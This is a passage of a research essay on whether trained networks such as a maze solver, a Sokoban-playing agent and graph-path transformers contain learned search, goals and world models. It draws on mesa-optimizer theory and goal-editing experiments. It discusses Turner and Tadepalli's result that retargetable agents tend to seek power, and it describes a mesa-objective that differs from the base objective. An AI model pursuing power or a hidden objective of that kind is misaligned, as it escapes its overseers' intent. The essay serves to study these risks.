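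Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they hadn't found. The result also means that their edits didn't widen the agent's range, since every square they could target by editing the network was one where they could have put the cheese.

The edits may have changed where the network represented the cheese as being, rather than the agent's goal of going to it. In another of their experiments, subtracting the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which fits this interpretation. It therefore seems better to describe the agent as having a fixed goal, "go to the cheese", and to treat the cheese's location as part of the situation.

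A different edit looks more like a change in what the agent pursues. Mini and colleagues made a vector from the difference between a maze with an open path to the extreme top right and the same maze without one. Adding the vector made the agent more likely to go to the top-right corner, perhaps by raising that destination's priority. Surprisingly, subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there.

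Later researchers have edited larger systems. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) replaced a robot's instruction with meaningless filler and then edited one layer of the model. In four of the five models they tested, the edit made the robot do the task the original instruction had specified. But they point out that they supplied a goal where there was none, and didn't test whether an edit could override a competing instruction.

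Perales Valdes and Garg tested this. In one scene, the instruction was to pick up the bowl on the stove. Without changing the text, they replaced the model's internal features for "stove" with those for "wooden cabinet". With the best set of features, the robot picked up the bowl on the cabinet in 20 out of 20 runs. Random features never had this effect in that scene, although some kinds of random edit worked surprisingly often in others. Editing the goal word's features worked up to layer 6 when the instructions differed in an object's location, but only up to layer 2 when they differed in which object to move. When the researchers also replaced the features for the rest of the instruction and the camera information, they could redirect the robot up to layer 13. Information about the goal has apparently spread well beyond the goal word by the later layers.

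These edits are better evidence of a replaceable goal than Mini and colleagues' edits, because the robot does a different task in the same scene. But the unedited robot almost always does the new task when asked, so the edits still only select from goals it already accepts. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) edited plans instead of goals and confirmed that the plans they found inside a Sokoban-playing agent affect what it does.

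There is one small sign that editing an agent's internal representations can give it goals that its input can't express. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes an agent that receives a place to reach as its goal. The researchers set the agent's representation of every location in one room to the negative of its representation of the goal. The agent then reached the goal by routes that went around the room. Naming a destination can't express the goal "reach this place but stay out of that room". The experiment was preliminary, however, and came from a study of how agents explore while they are learning, so the same edit may not work in the same way on a trained agent.

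## What follows when a system can pursue more goals

A system that accepts many goals may need different machinery from one that pursues only a single goal. If so, the maze network's narrowness would affect what training was likely to put inside it, as well as how useful it is to study. People have made arguments of this kind about search, models of the environment and power-seeking, but "many goals" doesn't mean the same thing in all of them.

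### Dividing the work between training and the model

Hubinger and colleagues suppose that doing reasonably well in an environment takes some minimum amount of optimization, which either the training process or the trained model can supply. On their account, training should settle on the *x* that maximizes the total for each situation,

(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

As before, *P* is the number of bits that training can supply, *N* is the number of situations that each need a different policy, *x* is the number of bits the model itself supplies, and *f(x)* is the number of bits training uses to find such a model. The remaining *P* − *f(x)* bits go into tuning rules of thumb. Hubinger and colleagues expect *P* to be roughly proportional to the number of training steps.

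Suppose P = 1000 and f(x) = 10x, so that each bit the model can apply requires ten bits of training. P then limits x to at most 100.

| Situations | Total per situation | With x = 0 | With x = 100 | Best x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 5 | 200 − x | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| N = 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Any |
| N = 20 | 50 + x/2 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

With five situations, diverting ten bits from tuning means each situation loses two bits and gains only one. With twenty, each loses half a bit and still gains one, so the model should do all the optimizing.

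The jump from 0 to 100 happens only because f(x) is linear. If f(x) were x²/10, so that each extra bit used up more training than the last, the best *x* would be 25 at N = 5 and 100 at N = 20. In general, the best *x* is the point where the next bit would use up *N* bits of training. We should therefore expect many systems to combine tuned rules with some optimization of their own.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It assumes that *f(x)* doesn't depend on *N*, because an optimization algorithm looks much the same in any environment, though they concede that this is only roughly true. They also point out that a local method such as gradient descent may never reach a good search procedure if a partly developed one doesn't improve performance. Training may therefore not find the division of labour that would work best according to the formula.

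More goals increase *N* only if they require different policies, and *N* can be large even with one goal. A network that always has to join the same two opposite corners of a 25-cell maze has one goal, but there are 8,512 possible routes between those corners, depending on the walls, so *N* could be in the thousands. A thermostat with a dial has many goals, but the rule "heat when the room is colder than the dial" serves all of them. The relevant range here is mainly the variety of situations, and the maze network would have faced many different situations even if nobody had ever moved the marks.

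It is also unclear what counts as a different policy. Hubinger and colleagues admit that *N* is vague, because one can divide an environment into situations at several levels. In mazes, *N* is enormous if every route is a separate policy, but one could equally say that *N* is 1, because dead-end filling is a single rule that works on every acyclic maze. The formula assumes that tuning a model for one situation doesn't help with the others, which is false when a simple local rule covers them all. Varied environments favour systems that adapt to each situation, but some of these systems can adapt without searching.

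For the same reason, Hubinger and colleagues suggest restricting the tasks on which developers train AI systems, perhaps by building many specialized services instead of one general system. If their model is right, limiting the goals would achieve little unless the situations also became less varied.

### Learning a general method from one maze

Their compression argument, that a general procedure for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of turns, applies even if training contains only one maze. Suppose the route passes 5,000 junctions, with two choices at each. Listing the turns takes 5,000 bits, so a 2,000-bit general procedure is shorter. The procedure doesn't have to store the maze, because it receives the maze as input. If the route had only 1,000 junctions, the list would be shorter and the argument would favour memorizing the route.

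The two arguments can therefore give different conclusions for a single maze. At N = 1, the division-of-work formula favours search only if training uses fewer than *x* bits of optimization to give the model *x* bits of its own. The compression argument favours the general procedure whenever it is shorter than the list, however long it takes to run.

If the compression argument is right, a system could have a much wider range than its training required, but not necessarily a wide range of goals. A procedure that reads both endpoints from its input could find a path between any two points, but one that always heads for the bottom-right corner might do just as well on the training maze and be shorter to describe.

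DT-Net gives the argument some support. Its one reused block of layers learned a compact method that works on mazes with a hundred times as many cells as those in training. But the method fails on mazes with loops, so compression apparently produced a method only as general as the training data required. It is also unclear whether the network found the shortest method. Ordinary dead-end filling needs no special rule for mazes whose start has several openings, but DT-Net often fails on those mazes.

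The argument also depends on how strongly training favours short procedures over fast ones, since pressure for speed should make mesa-optimizers less likely. Hubinger and colleagues speculatively conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit for a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. A Boolean circuit has no loops, so it needs a separate copy of each step it repeats, and a long search makes it both larger and deeper.

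### What an agent's choices reveal

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a result about goals that a user supplies as input. (The conference version has the stronger title *General agents need world models*.) They conclude that an agent that does well enough at a sufficiently rich set of goals must have learned a transition model, which predicts what each action leads to.

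The theorem applies to an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state and doesn't randomize. Each subgoal is to reach certain states immediately, at the next step or eventually. A goal of *depth* *n* is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a set of such sequences, any of which satisfies the goal.

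Let *P* now be the true probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state, and let P̂ be an estimate of it. The agent has a failure rate of δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then someone who only observes which actions the agent chooses for different goals can estimate every transition with an error of

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

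For a transition with probability one half and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.0075 at depth 10,001. Even for an agent with δ = 0.9, the bound is about 0.022 at depth 10,001.

The proof works by giving the agent carefully designed choices. Suppose a lever opens a door 30% of the time, and the door closes again after each attempt. We tell the agent to do one of the following:

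- take action *a*, then try the lever ten times and have the door open at most *k* times
- take action *b*, then try the lever ten times and have the door open more than *k* times

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | b |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | b |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | b |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | a |

The agent can't control how often the door opens, so it should choose whichever result is more likely. An optimal agent switches from *b* to *a* at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 3/10. A less reliable agent may switch too early or too late, but δ limits how far off it can be. More attempts give a finer estimate. With *m* attempts the goal has depth 2m + 1, because each attempt has two steps, using the lever and getting a particular result. If a transition is certain or impossible, the procedure recovers its probability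 exactly.

This doesn't work for agents whose goals all concern the next state. Such an agent only has to identify the action most likely to succeed. Two equally good levers might both open the door 1% of the time or 99% of the time, and the agent could make the same choices in either case. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even an optimal agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

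They also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error at depth 50 fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. This is good evidence that the extraction method works. But the agents were designed to learn an explicit transition model and plan with it, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent not designed to learn a model would acquire one.

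*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize and agents that see only part of the state. For randomizing agents, the extension requires δ to be less than one half. This is because an agent that tossed a coin between *a* and *b* would succeed half the time for every *k*, so it would always do at least half as well as the best agent, but its choices would reveal nothing.

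Cifuentes's proof also needs a smaller set of goals. In the original proof, a goal lists every order in which the allowed results could occur, and ten attempts at the lever give 1,024 orders to divide between the two options. Cifuentes shows that goals with a width of two are enough, with an error that shrinks as log *n* ÷ *n*. So the agent doesn't have to be good at everything, but its goals must be long and involve the right comparisons.

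The theorem is about the information in an agent's policy, and Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show that the agent uses a transition model to plan. An enormous table that stored the right action for every history and goal would also satisfy the theorem. We therefore can't conclude that an agent with many goals is a mesa-optimizer under the 2019 definition. It is also unsettled how much we can infer about a system's structure from its behaviour alone. A reader commenting on *Clarifying the agent like structure problem* asked whether a single system that steers distant parts of the world without a world model or planning would disprove the proposed link between behaviour and structure. The reply was that it could in principle, but might only show that the problem needed a better description.

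The maze network doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. It draws a picture instead of acting, and a user can't ask it for a sequence of subgoals or offer it alternatives. More importantly, each input is a new environment, and the image already shows where one can go from each cell. One can still recover the maze from the network's answers, but this only returns the map we supplied. If the network solved all 28 pairs in the eight-cell maze, the seven routes with only two cells would give the seven openings.

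If the maze were always the same and the image never showed its walls, a wider range of goals would require a more complete model, even though every goal had the same simple form. An agent that only had to go from A to E could store the route through B, C and D and nothing about F, G or H. An agent that could join any two cells would need information about all seven openings. The second agent might still store 28 routes and look up the one it needed.

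### Learning the goal after seeing the maze

An older and more famous claim is the "good regulator theorem", which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970 in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator keeps an outcome steady, as a thermostat does with temperature. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that Conant and Ashby prove much less than their title claims. They show only that the best regulator, if it has no unnecessary randomness, always gives the same output for the same state of the system. A device that just copies the state would count as a model of it, and Richens and colleagues point out that a device with the same output for every state would too.

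According to *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, people still debate whether the 1970 paper shows what it claims. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that artificial-life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. Their own theorem is about how an observer can interpret a successful regulator, so it is closer to the test of whether a system is best described as an agent than to a claim about the system's machinery.

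Wentworth's replacement is closer to the question about goals. His regulator receives some data, keeps a summary of it, and then receives a second input that determines which "game" it has to play. He shows that the summary must amount to a full set of probabilities for the state of the system, given the data, if these conditions hold:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- It must store what it needs from the first input until the second arrives.
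- It stores as little information as it can.
- Whenever two sets of data support different beliefs about the system, at least one game has a different best strategy under each.

The last condition requires a range of goals, and joining different pairs of points in a maze is enough to meet it. Suppose someone studies a 25-cell acyclic maze, loses sight of it, and only then learns which cells to join. If she knows in advance that they will be two particular opposite corners, she only has to remember which of the 8,512 possible routes is correct, which takes at most about 13 bits. She has to remember the whole maze if they could be any pair, because any two different mazes differ in whether there is an opening between some pair of neighbouring cells, so the correct route between those cells differs too. There are 557,568,000 possible mazes, so she needs about 29 bits if they are all equally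 likely.

A family of goals can therefore look very narrow and still require a complete model. The maze network doesn't need one because it receives an image of both the marks and the walls at every step. A fairer test would give a network the walls first and the marks later, with only limited memory in between.

Wentworth compares his argument with the one about mesa-optimizers because in both cases a limit on information can force a system to use something more general. Hubinger and colleagues describe one such limit in evolution, which selects DNA and so shapes the detailed structure of brains only indirectly. Gradient descent sets a network's parameters directly, so they don't expect it to face the same limit.

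One reader of Wentworth's post doubted that real training data would be varied enough to make every difference in the environment matter, and expected a network to keep the information that had affected its performance so far. That expectation seems more realistic, and it suggests that a system with a moderately wide range of goals would have a partial model. *A generalization of the good regulator theorem* discusses an earlier and weaker version of Wentworth's theorem, which already allowed for a regulator with imperfect knowledge of the system. But even his strongest version concerns what a system remembers, not whether it searches when it acts.

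### Retargetability and power

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, are concerned with what a system tends to do when someone could point it at many different goals. They consider a decision procedure with an adjustable setting θ, such as a reward function, and two sets of outcomes, A and B. Let p(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure produces an outcome in A. In the simplest case, the procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if there is some rearrangement φ of the settings such that

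if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φθ) < p(B | φθ)

A single rearrangement turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If each setting that favours A has *n* rearranged versions that favour B, and no two settings share any of these versions, then among the rearranged versions of any given setting, at least *n* times as many favour B as favour A.

Turner and Tadepalli's first example is a simplified game of Pac-Man, which can end with the player dying to a ghost, eating an apple or eating a cherry. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Two make death the best ending, and the other four make a fruit the best ending. Staying alive is therefore best under most assignments, although none of them gives survival any value of its own. Turner and Tadepalli describe staying alive as seeking power because a living player can still reach more than one ending.

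An earlier paper by Turner and others showed similar tendencies for optimal policies, but this result also covers procedures that are far from optimal. The procedure must still be competent enough to be retargeted. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a standard learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so changing the rewards for objects elsewhere can't make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, and hence to produce agents that seek power under most reward functions.

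They treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces. A training process can therefore be highly retargetable even if each reward function produces an agent with one fixed goal. Retargetability in this sense differs from the range of a system's goal family, which includes only the goals the system can take on without changing its parameters. The definition of retargetability also covers goals supplied as input, if we treat the input as θ.

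The result is a count of settings, and developers don't choose settings at random. In another of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, a procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. It is retargetable, and five of its six settings lead to survival, but someone who always enters 1 will always get death. They say that their results don't prove that developers will build AI systems that seek power over the world. The results wouldn't apply to a system that isn't retargetable, and wouldn't be worrying if the system were aligned with human interests. Applying results about reward functions to a trained agent's goals is also speculative, since they accept that training an agent on a reward doesn't ensure that it will pursue that reward.

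Some of this mathematics also applies to the maze network. In the eight-cell maze, a branch runs from C through G to H, and F connects only to B. The correct route passes through C or ends there for 23 of the 28 pairs. The exceptions are A–B, A–F, B–F, D–E and G–H. A network that joins every pair correctly will therefore include C for more than four times as many goals as it omits it. Turner and Tadepalli describe this kind of tendency, but it would be strange to call it seeking power here. The network includes C because C lies on those routes, and drawing C doesn't make anything else possible afterwards.

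An agent walking through the maze would have options to preserve. Suppose it starts at A, can't turn back, and receives a reward that depends on whether it finishes at F, E or H. At B it can go to F, or go to C and still have a choice between E and H. For the same reason as in Pac-Man, two-thirds of the ways of assigning three different rewards favour going to C. The maze network never makes a choice like this, however many pairs of points it can join, because the user has already fixed both endpoints and the network's answer doesn't affect which goals it can achieve later.

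## Learned planners for harder tasks

The maze network has no options to lose, but a player of the puzzle game Sokoban can lose them easily. The player walks around a grid and must push every box onto a target square, one box at a time. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and makes the level unsolvable. Playing well requires looking ahead, so researchers often use Sokoban to test planning programs. The game is also PSPACE-complete, which means roughly that every known method for solving all levels takes explosively more work as levels get bigger.

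Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network to play Sokoban by *model-free* reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for playing well but gave it no model of the rules and no search procedure. The levels are 10×10 grids with four boxes and a border of wall, which leaves an 8×8 area to play in. The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which applies the same convolutional layers repeatedly to a grid of features, as the maze network does. It runs through three layers three times before each move. Unlike the maze network, it then has to act, and it carries its features over to the next move.

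### What the network does with extra time

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour because they didn't want a definition that would exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. They looked for signs that a network copes with new situations, learns from fairly little data, and plays better when it has more time.

The network did well on all of these. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. On levels with seven boxes, more than any level had in training, its solve rate was only 3.5% lower. To test the effect of time, the researchers made the network wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level, while it kept receiving the same picture and its moves had no effect. Waiting improved the solve rate by about 5% on medium-difficulty levels, which an earlier network had failed to solve in ten attempts.

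For *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues retrained the same design. Their network has 1.29 million parameters and solves 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels without waiting. They report that six waiting steps, which they call *thinking steps*, raise the success rate by 4.7%. They don't say whether they mean percentage points, but they probably do, which would bring the rate to 81.3%. A relative gain of 4.7% would bring it to 80.2%.

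The extra steps mainly prevent hasty moves. On levels that the network solved only after waiting, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait. In one level, it pushed a box in a way that permanently blocked another from reaching its target.

The trained network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that this "pacing" gives it time to finish a plan. Most circles start within the first five steps of a level, and forcing the network to take six thinking steps at the start removes about three-quarters of these early circles. The researchers also made the network wait when it was about to pace, for the same number of steps as the pacing would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then made the same moves for at least the next 30 steps as it would have made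 after pacing.

This is good evidence that the network does useful computation in that time, but much weaker evidence that it searches. DT-Net also needs more steps for larger mazes, and apparently uses them to fill dead ends.

### Finding a plan inside the network

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching for one. A plan is a sequence of future actions. Search means generating several partial or complete plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and choosing the one with the highest value. A network could build a plan by rules of thumb, without comparing it with any other plan.

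The researchers looked for plans using linear probes, which are simple formulas trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations. One probe used the activations for each square to predict the direction, if any, in which a box would next leave that square. It was over 90% accurate for moves up to 50 steps ahead.

A probe can detect information that the network never uses. The researchers therefore edited the activations so that the probe would predict a different direction for a box, and checked whether the box then went that way. It did in 49.3% of cases. Edits that would have got a box stuck often failed, so they also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked, which was 82.5% of cases. With a similar probe for the agent's own movements, the two success rates were only 7.1% and 20.7%. The network seems to plan mainly in terms of where the boxes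 will go.

At about the same time, Bush and colleagues studied whether agents of this design plan or only use complicated heuristics. They used the same kinds of probe and tested their edits on 200 handmade levels. Taufeeque and colleagues tested theirs on 24,000 positions from difficult levels, and needed a more precise edit to get an effect there. Both groups concluded that the network acts on a plan.

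The network can also recover from a bad plan. In a nearly empty level, the researchers forced a box along a roundabout route for four steps and then stopped interfering. The network found a shorter route and abandoned the roundabout one. This clearly differs from the maze network, because dead-end filling has no way to prefer the shorter of two open routes.

However, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network does not search. They had seen it revise plans, but hadn't found it representing several plans at once or assigning a value to each. Levels that required A\*, a standard search algorithm, to examine more positions also didn't generally require more thinking steps from the network.

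### How the plan grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the same network's weights and found a much simpler description of its plans. The network's three layers have 32 channels each, and a channel is a grid with one number per square. Many channels, which the researchers call *path channels*, stand for a direction. If the "right" channel for boxes is strongly active at a square, a box that reaches that square will go right. They count 59 path channels among the 96. The other 37 mostly hold the next action or the positions of objects, or have no clear meaning.

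Suppose a box is in row 1, column 1, and its target is in row 3, column 3, with open floor between them. Two of the possible routes look like this, with each square written as (row, column):

| Route | Squares active in the "down" channel | Squares active in the "right" channel |
|---|---|---|
| Down, then right | (1,1) and (2,1) | (3,1) and (3,2) |
| Right, then down | (1,3) and (2,3) | (1,1) and (1,2) |

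The network can represent both routes at once, and they conflict only at the box's own square, (1,1).

Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves further ahead. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The later move stays in a long-term channel until the earlier one is done, then appears in a short-term channel.

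To check that the path channels hold the plan, the researchers erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, while still letting them respond to the current picture. This lowered the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the 37 other channels. The larger number of path channels could explain part of this gap, but erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

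They also edited the channels directly and measured how often this made the agent take a different action, as intended:

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that broadcast the next action to every square | 99.7% |
| Channels that hold the next action at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| The earlier probe for box movements | 82.5% |
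| The earlier probe for agent movements | 20.7% |

The two highest scores have little to do with planning, because the channels that got them sit just before the output, and we would expect such channels to control it in almost any network. The score for the box-movement channels is more informative, because it is slightly better than the probe's and the researchers didn't have to train anything to read the plan. The low score for the agent-movement channels is partly an artefact of the test, since these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box and the test included times when it was.

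The network builds its plans from both ends. Its input layers activate short path segments leading away from each box and towards each target. Small arrays of weights, which Taufeeque and colleagues call *plan extension kernels*, then extend these segments one square at a time until they meet. Some kernels extend a path straight ahead and others turn it. The straight ones are stronger, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue straight.

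Leaving out the turns and many details of the network, one can sketch the update as

new A_d(q) = A_d(q) + a × [A_d(q − d) + A_d(q + d)] − c × S_d(q) + I_d(q)

A_d(q) is the activation for direction *d* at square *q*. The squares before and after *q* in that direction are q − d and q + d. S_d(q) is the total activation for the other directions at *q*. I_d(q) comes from the picture and has positive values that start paths and negative values at obstacles. The weights *a* and *c* are positive.

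The bracketed part of the formula extends a path forwards from a box and backwards from a target. It also implicitly encodes the effect of a push, because a box pushed right from *q* ends up one square to the right. Taufeeque and colleagues regard these kernels as part of a learned transition model, although nobody trained the network to predict the next position.

The same terms let the network backtrack. If a path runs into a wall, the wall's negative value spreads back along the path and weakens it, so an alternative can take over. In one 20×20 level, the path growing back from the target went straight at a fork, turned, and hit a wall. The negative value spread back to the fork, and the path grew along the other branch until it met the piece coming from the box. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the network drew its path through the wall. They then made similar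 edits on 512 levels, changing a negative square to positive where a plan was fading next to it. This stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones. The lower figure may be because negative values in short-term channels have other uses.

One of these uses is choosing between routes, which the term with *c* in the sketch represents. Short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, so usually only the strongest stays active. When a box had two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one suppressed the other within about two steps. When the researchers removed the weights connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active.

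The researchers used this understanding to make the network solve much larger levels. Activations fade as a path gets longer, which doesn't matter on 10×10 levels but prevents the network from completing long paths. Without further training, the researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the network's features, and replaced its fixed-size output layer with a small probe. The network then solved a 40×40 version of the level with the fork. The main text gives the multiplier as 1.4, but in the appendix the network solves the level at 1.2 and gets stuck in a loop at 1.4, so 1.2 seems to be the right figure. The same change increased the size of the largest zigzag level the network could solve from 15×15 to 25×25.

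### Is the Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that "agentic mesa-optimizers exist" and say their work settles the question. The network acts in an environment over many steps, and its actions follow its plan, so "agentic" seems fair. Training also clearly produced the planning procedure. The competition between directions appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps, and four other networks trained from different starting points developed similar channels and kernels. It is less clear whether the procedure is an optimizer.

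The Sokoban network has a much stronger claim to be searching than a network that fills dead ends. It represents alternative routes, tests them against obstacles, drops those that fail, and settles on one that works. This is close to the strict reading of "searching" in the 2019 definition, which requires a system to form candidate routes and test or score them. It also weakens one reason for the group's earlier doubts, because the network can keep two routes active at once. Sokoban levels also have open floor with many loops, where DT-Net would leave several routes in its answer.

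The way the network compares routes fits the claim less well. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues on the same work, defines optimization as considering many plans and picking the best by some evaluation criterion. The natural candidate for that criterion is the strength of the path channels, which targets raise and obstacles lower. Both effects spread along the path, and the network chooses the strongest direction. This strength resembles a *value function*, which estimates how much reward an action will lead to, and the slides cautiously call it "sort of a value function".

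But the path channels don't account for the 0.1 penalty on each step, which should give a long route a lower value than a short one. The network usually takes the shorter route because its two ends meet sooner. The researchers tested this by filling in most of two routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, and leaving two squares missing from each. The network chose the longer one, although its six extra squares would reduce the reward by at least 0.6. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one.

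Even if this shows that the Sokoban network doesn't evaluate its plans and just accepts whichever finishes first, breadth-first search does the same. Both extend alternatives until one reaches the goal, so if we count breadth-first search as search, we should probably count the network too. Someone who thinks search requires complete plans with explicit scores should reject both.

The network does seem to have information about its plan's length. Besides choosing moves, it outputs an estimate of its future reward, and this estimate is used in training. Taufeeque and colleagues think the network probably makes the estimate by counting active squares in the path channels. If they are right, it computes something close to the length of its plan but doesn't use it to choose between routes. That would be a small example of a mesa-objective that differs from the base objective. The researchers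 call the difference benign, and in ordinary levels it hardly matters. They saw it only after editing the network's starting state.

A more serious problem is that the explanation mostly covers how one box gets to one target, which is the part of Sokoban most like solving a maze. The harder part is deciding which box should go where, and in what order, so that none of them blocks another. The agent sometimes moves one box a little, then another, then returns to the first, and the researchers can't yet explain how it decides when to switch. Small changes that shouldn't matter, such as moving the agent by one square, can also change which plan it chooses. In one level described in the 2024 paper, the agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target. This could happen if each box had its own path to a target and nothing reliably checked the whole arrangement, but nobody has shown that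 this is the cause.

The evidence therefore supports a slightly narrower claim than Taufeeque and colleagues make. Training produced an agent that searches for paths and acts on what it finds. We don't yet know whether it also searches through arrangements of boxes, which determine whether it gets the reward for finishing a level.

### The goals a Sokoban player can have

The Sokoban network's range of goals is not much wider than the maze network's. A user can choose where to put the targets, and the network will try to put a box on each. There are 635,376 ways to choose four target squares in an empty 8×8 room, but all of these goals have the form "put boxes on these squares", just as all of the maze network's goals have the form "join these cells".

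The targets are interchangeable, so a user can't ask the agent to send a particular box to a particular target. Nor can the user ask it to leave a box alone, finish in a chosen corner, or trap a box on purpose. Some of these goals would require hardly any new mechanisms in the network. A researcher might be able to make it send one box to one target by editing the path channels, but the researcher would then be supplying the plan, so the edit wouldn't widen the network's range of goals.

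The two networks differ more in the variety of situations they have to deal with. The same empty room with four boxes allows about 38 million arrangements of the boxes and the agent. The path channels and the other 37 channels together contain only 9,600 numbers, so the Sokoban network can't have a separate number for each arrangement, whereas the maze network has one for each place in the maze. This difference might explain why Sokoban produced a more search-like procedure, even though both networks have narrow goal families. The comparison can't establish this, because the networks also differ in their training and only one of them has to act.

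### Transformers that find paths in graphs

Transformers can also learn to find paths, but they have no grid of squares along which a path can grow. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on graphs with one-way links and no loops. Each input listed a graph's links in random order, along with a start and a goal. The correct output was the next point on a path from the start to the goal.

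The transformer's performance depended heavily on its training graphs. In simple random graphs, the goal is usually only a step or two away, and a transformer trained on these did badly when it had to look further ahead. The researchers then generated graphs that required varying amounts of lookahead and made shortcuts useless. They define lookahead as the length of the correct path or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter, since a system can stop once it has either found the goal or ruled out everything else. A transformer trained on the new graphs did almost perfectly on all of their test sets. The maze network, by contrast, was trained on mazes without loops, which allowed it to learn a method that works only on trees.

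Ma and Sojoudi's proof did not settle whether a transformer could learn to search without a demonstration of every step. Saparov and colleagues trained their transformer on only the correct next point, and it still learned a general search method.

In the method, called *path-merging*, the transformer keeps a set for every point in the graph, listing other points that can be reached from it. Each layer combines these sets. If point 3 can be reached from point 1, and point 5 from point 3, the next layer adds point 5 to the set for point 1. When every merge works, the distance the sets cover doubles with each layer, from one step to two, four and eight, so a few layers can cover long paths. Presumably the transformer then picks a neighbour of the start whose set contains the goal.

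Path-merging is an odd kind of search because most of its computation depends little on the goal. The transformer computes which nodes can be reached from each node, and it could use almost all of that work for a different goal in the same graph. This seems closer to making a map and then consulting it. Unlike dead-end filling, though, path-merging does consider alternatives and check them against the goal.

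The method was also hard to learn on larger graphs, and making the transformer bigger didn't remove the difficulty. The main experiments used graphs of up to 41 points. A transformer trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could also handle lookaheads of 13 and 14, but none longer. Writing out intermediate steps made the task easier to learn, but the transformers still struggled on larger graphs.

Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Journey*, found something quite different in a transformer with only two layers. It had to write out a shortest path, one point at a time, in graphs with at most ten points, two-way links and sometimes loops. It got 99.42% of the test paths right.

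Its first layer gives each link in the graph a position in an abstract space, and links that are close together in the graph tend to be close together in this space. The positions resemble those from a standard mathematical technique. One draws a new graph in which every link becomes a point, and joins two of these points if the original links share an end. If A is the table of which points are joined, and D is the diagonal table of how many neighbours each has, one calculates

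L = D^(−1/2) (D − A) D^(−1/2)

The eigenvectors of L with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues then supply the coordinates. The transformer's second layer attends to links that contain the current point and links that contain the target. Cohen and colleagues inferred that the transformer moves along the link that looks closest to the target, then repeats. They wrote a program that does this without a neural network, and it was right 99.32% of the time. They found no sign of the usual step-by-step algorithms for shortest paths.

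This transformer scores each possible next link and takes the best, but it never follows an alternative to see where it leads, so it seems wrong to call this search, even though the estimated distances make its guesses very good. Read literally, the requirement for scored candidates does fit it better than it fits the Sokoban network. However, an image classifier also scores every possible label and picks the highest, and Hubinger and colleagues don't regard classifiers as optimizers. If scoring the available outputs were enough, nearly every neural network would be a mesa-optimizer.

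A network can also compare the true lengths of paths. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, studied a graph network that predicts each point's distance from a starting point. They reduced its 18,240 internal connections to a circuit with just 10 parameters, which carries out the Bellman–Ford algorithm. At each step, the algorithm updates the distance *d* to a point *v* by

d(v) ← the smallest value of d(u) + w(u, v) among v's neighbours u

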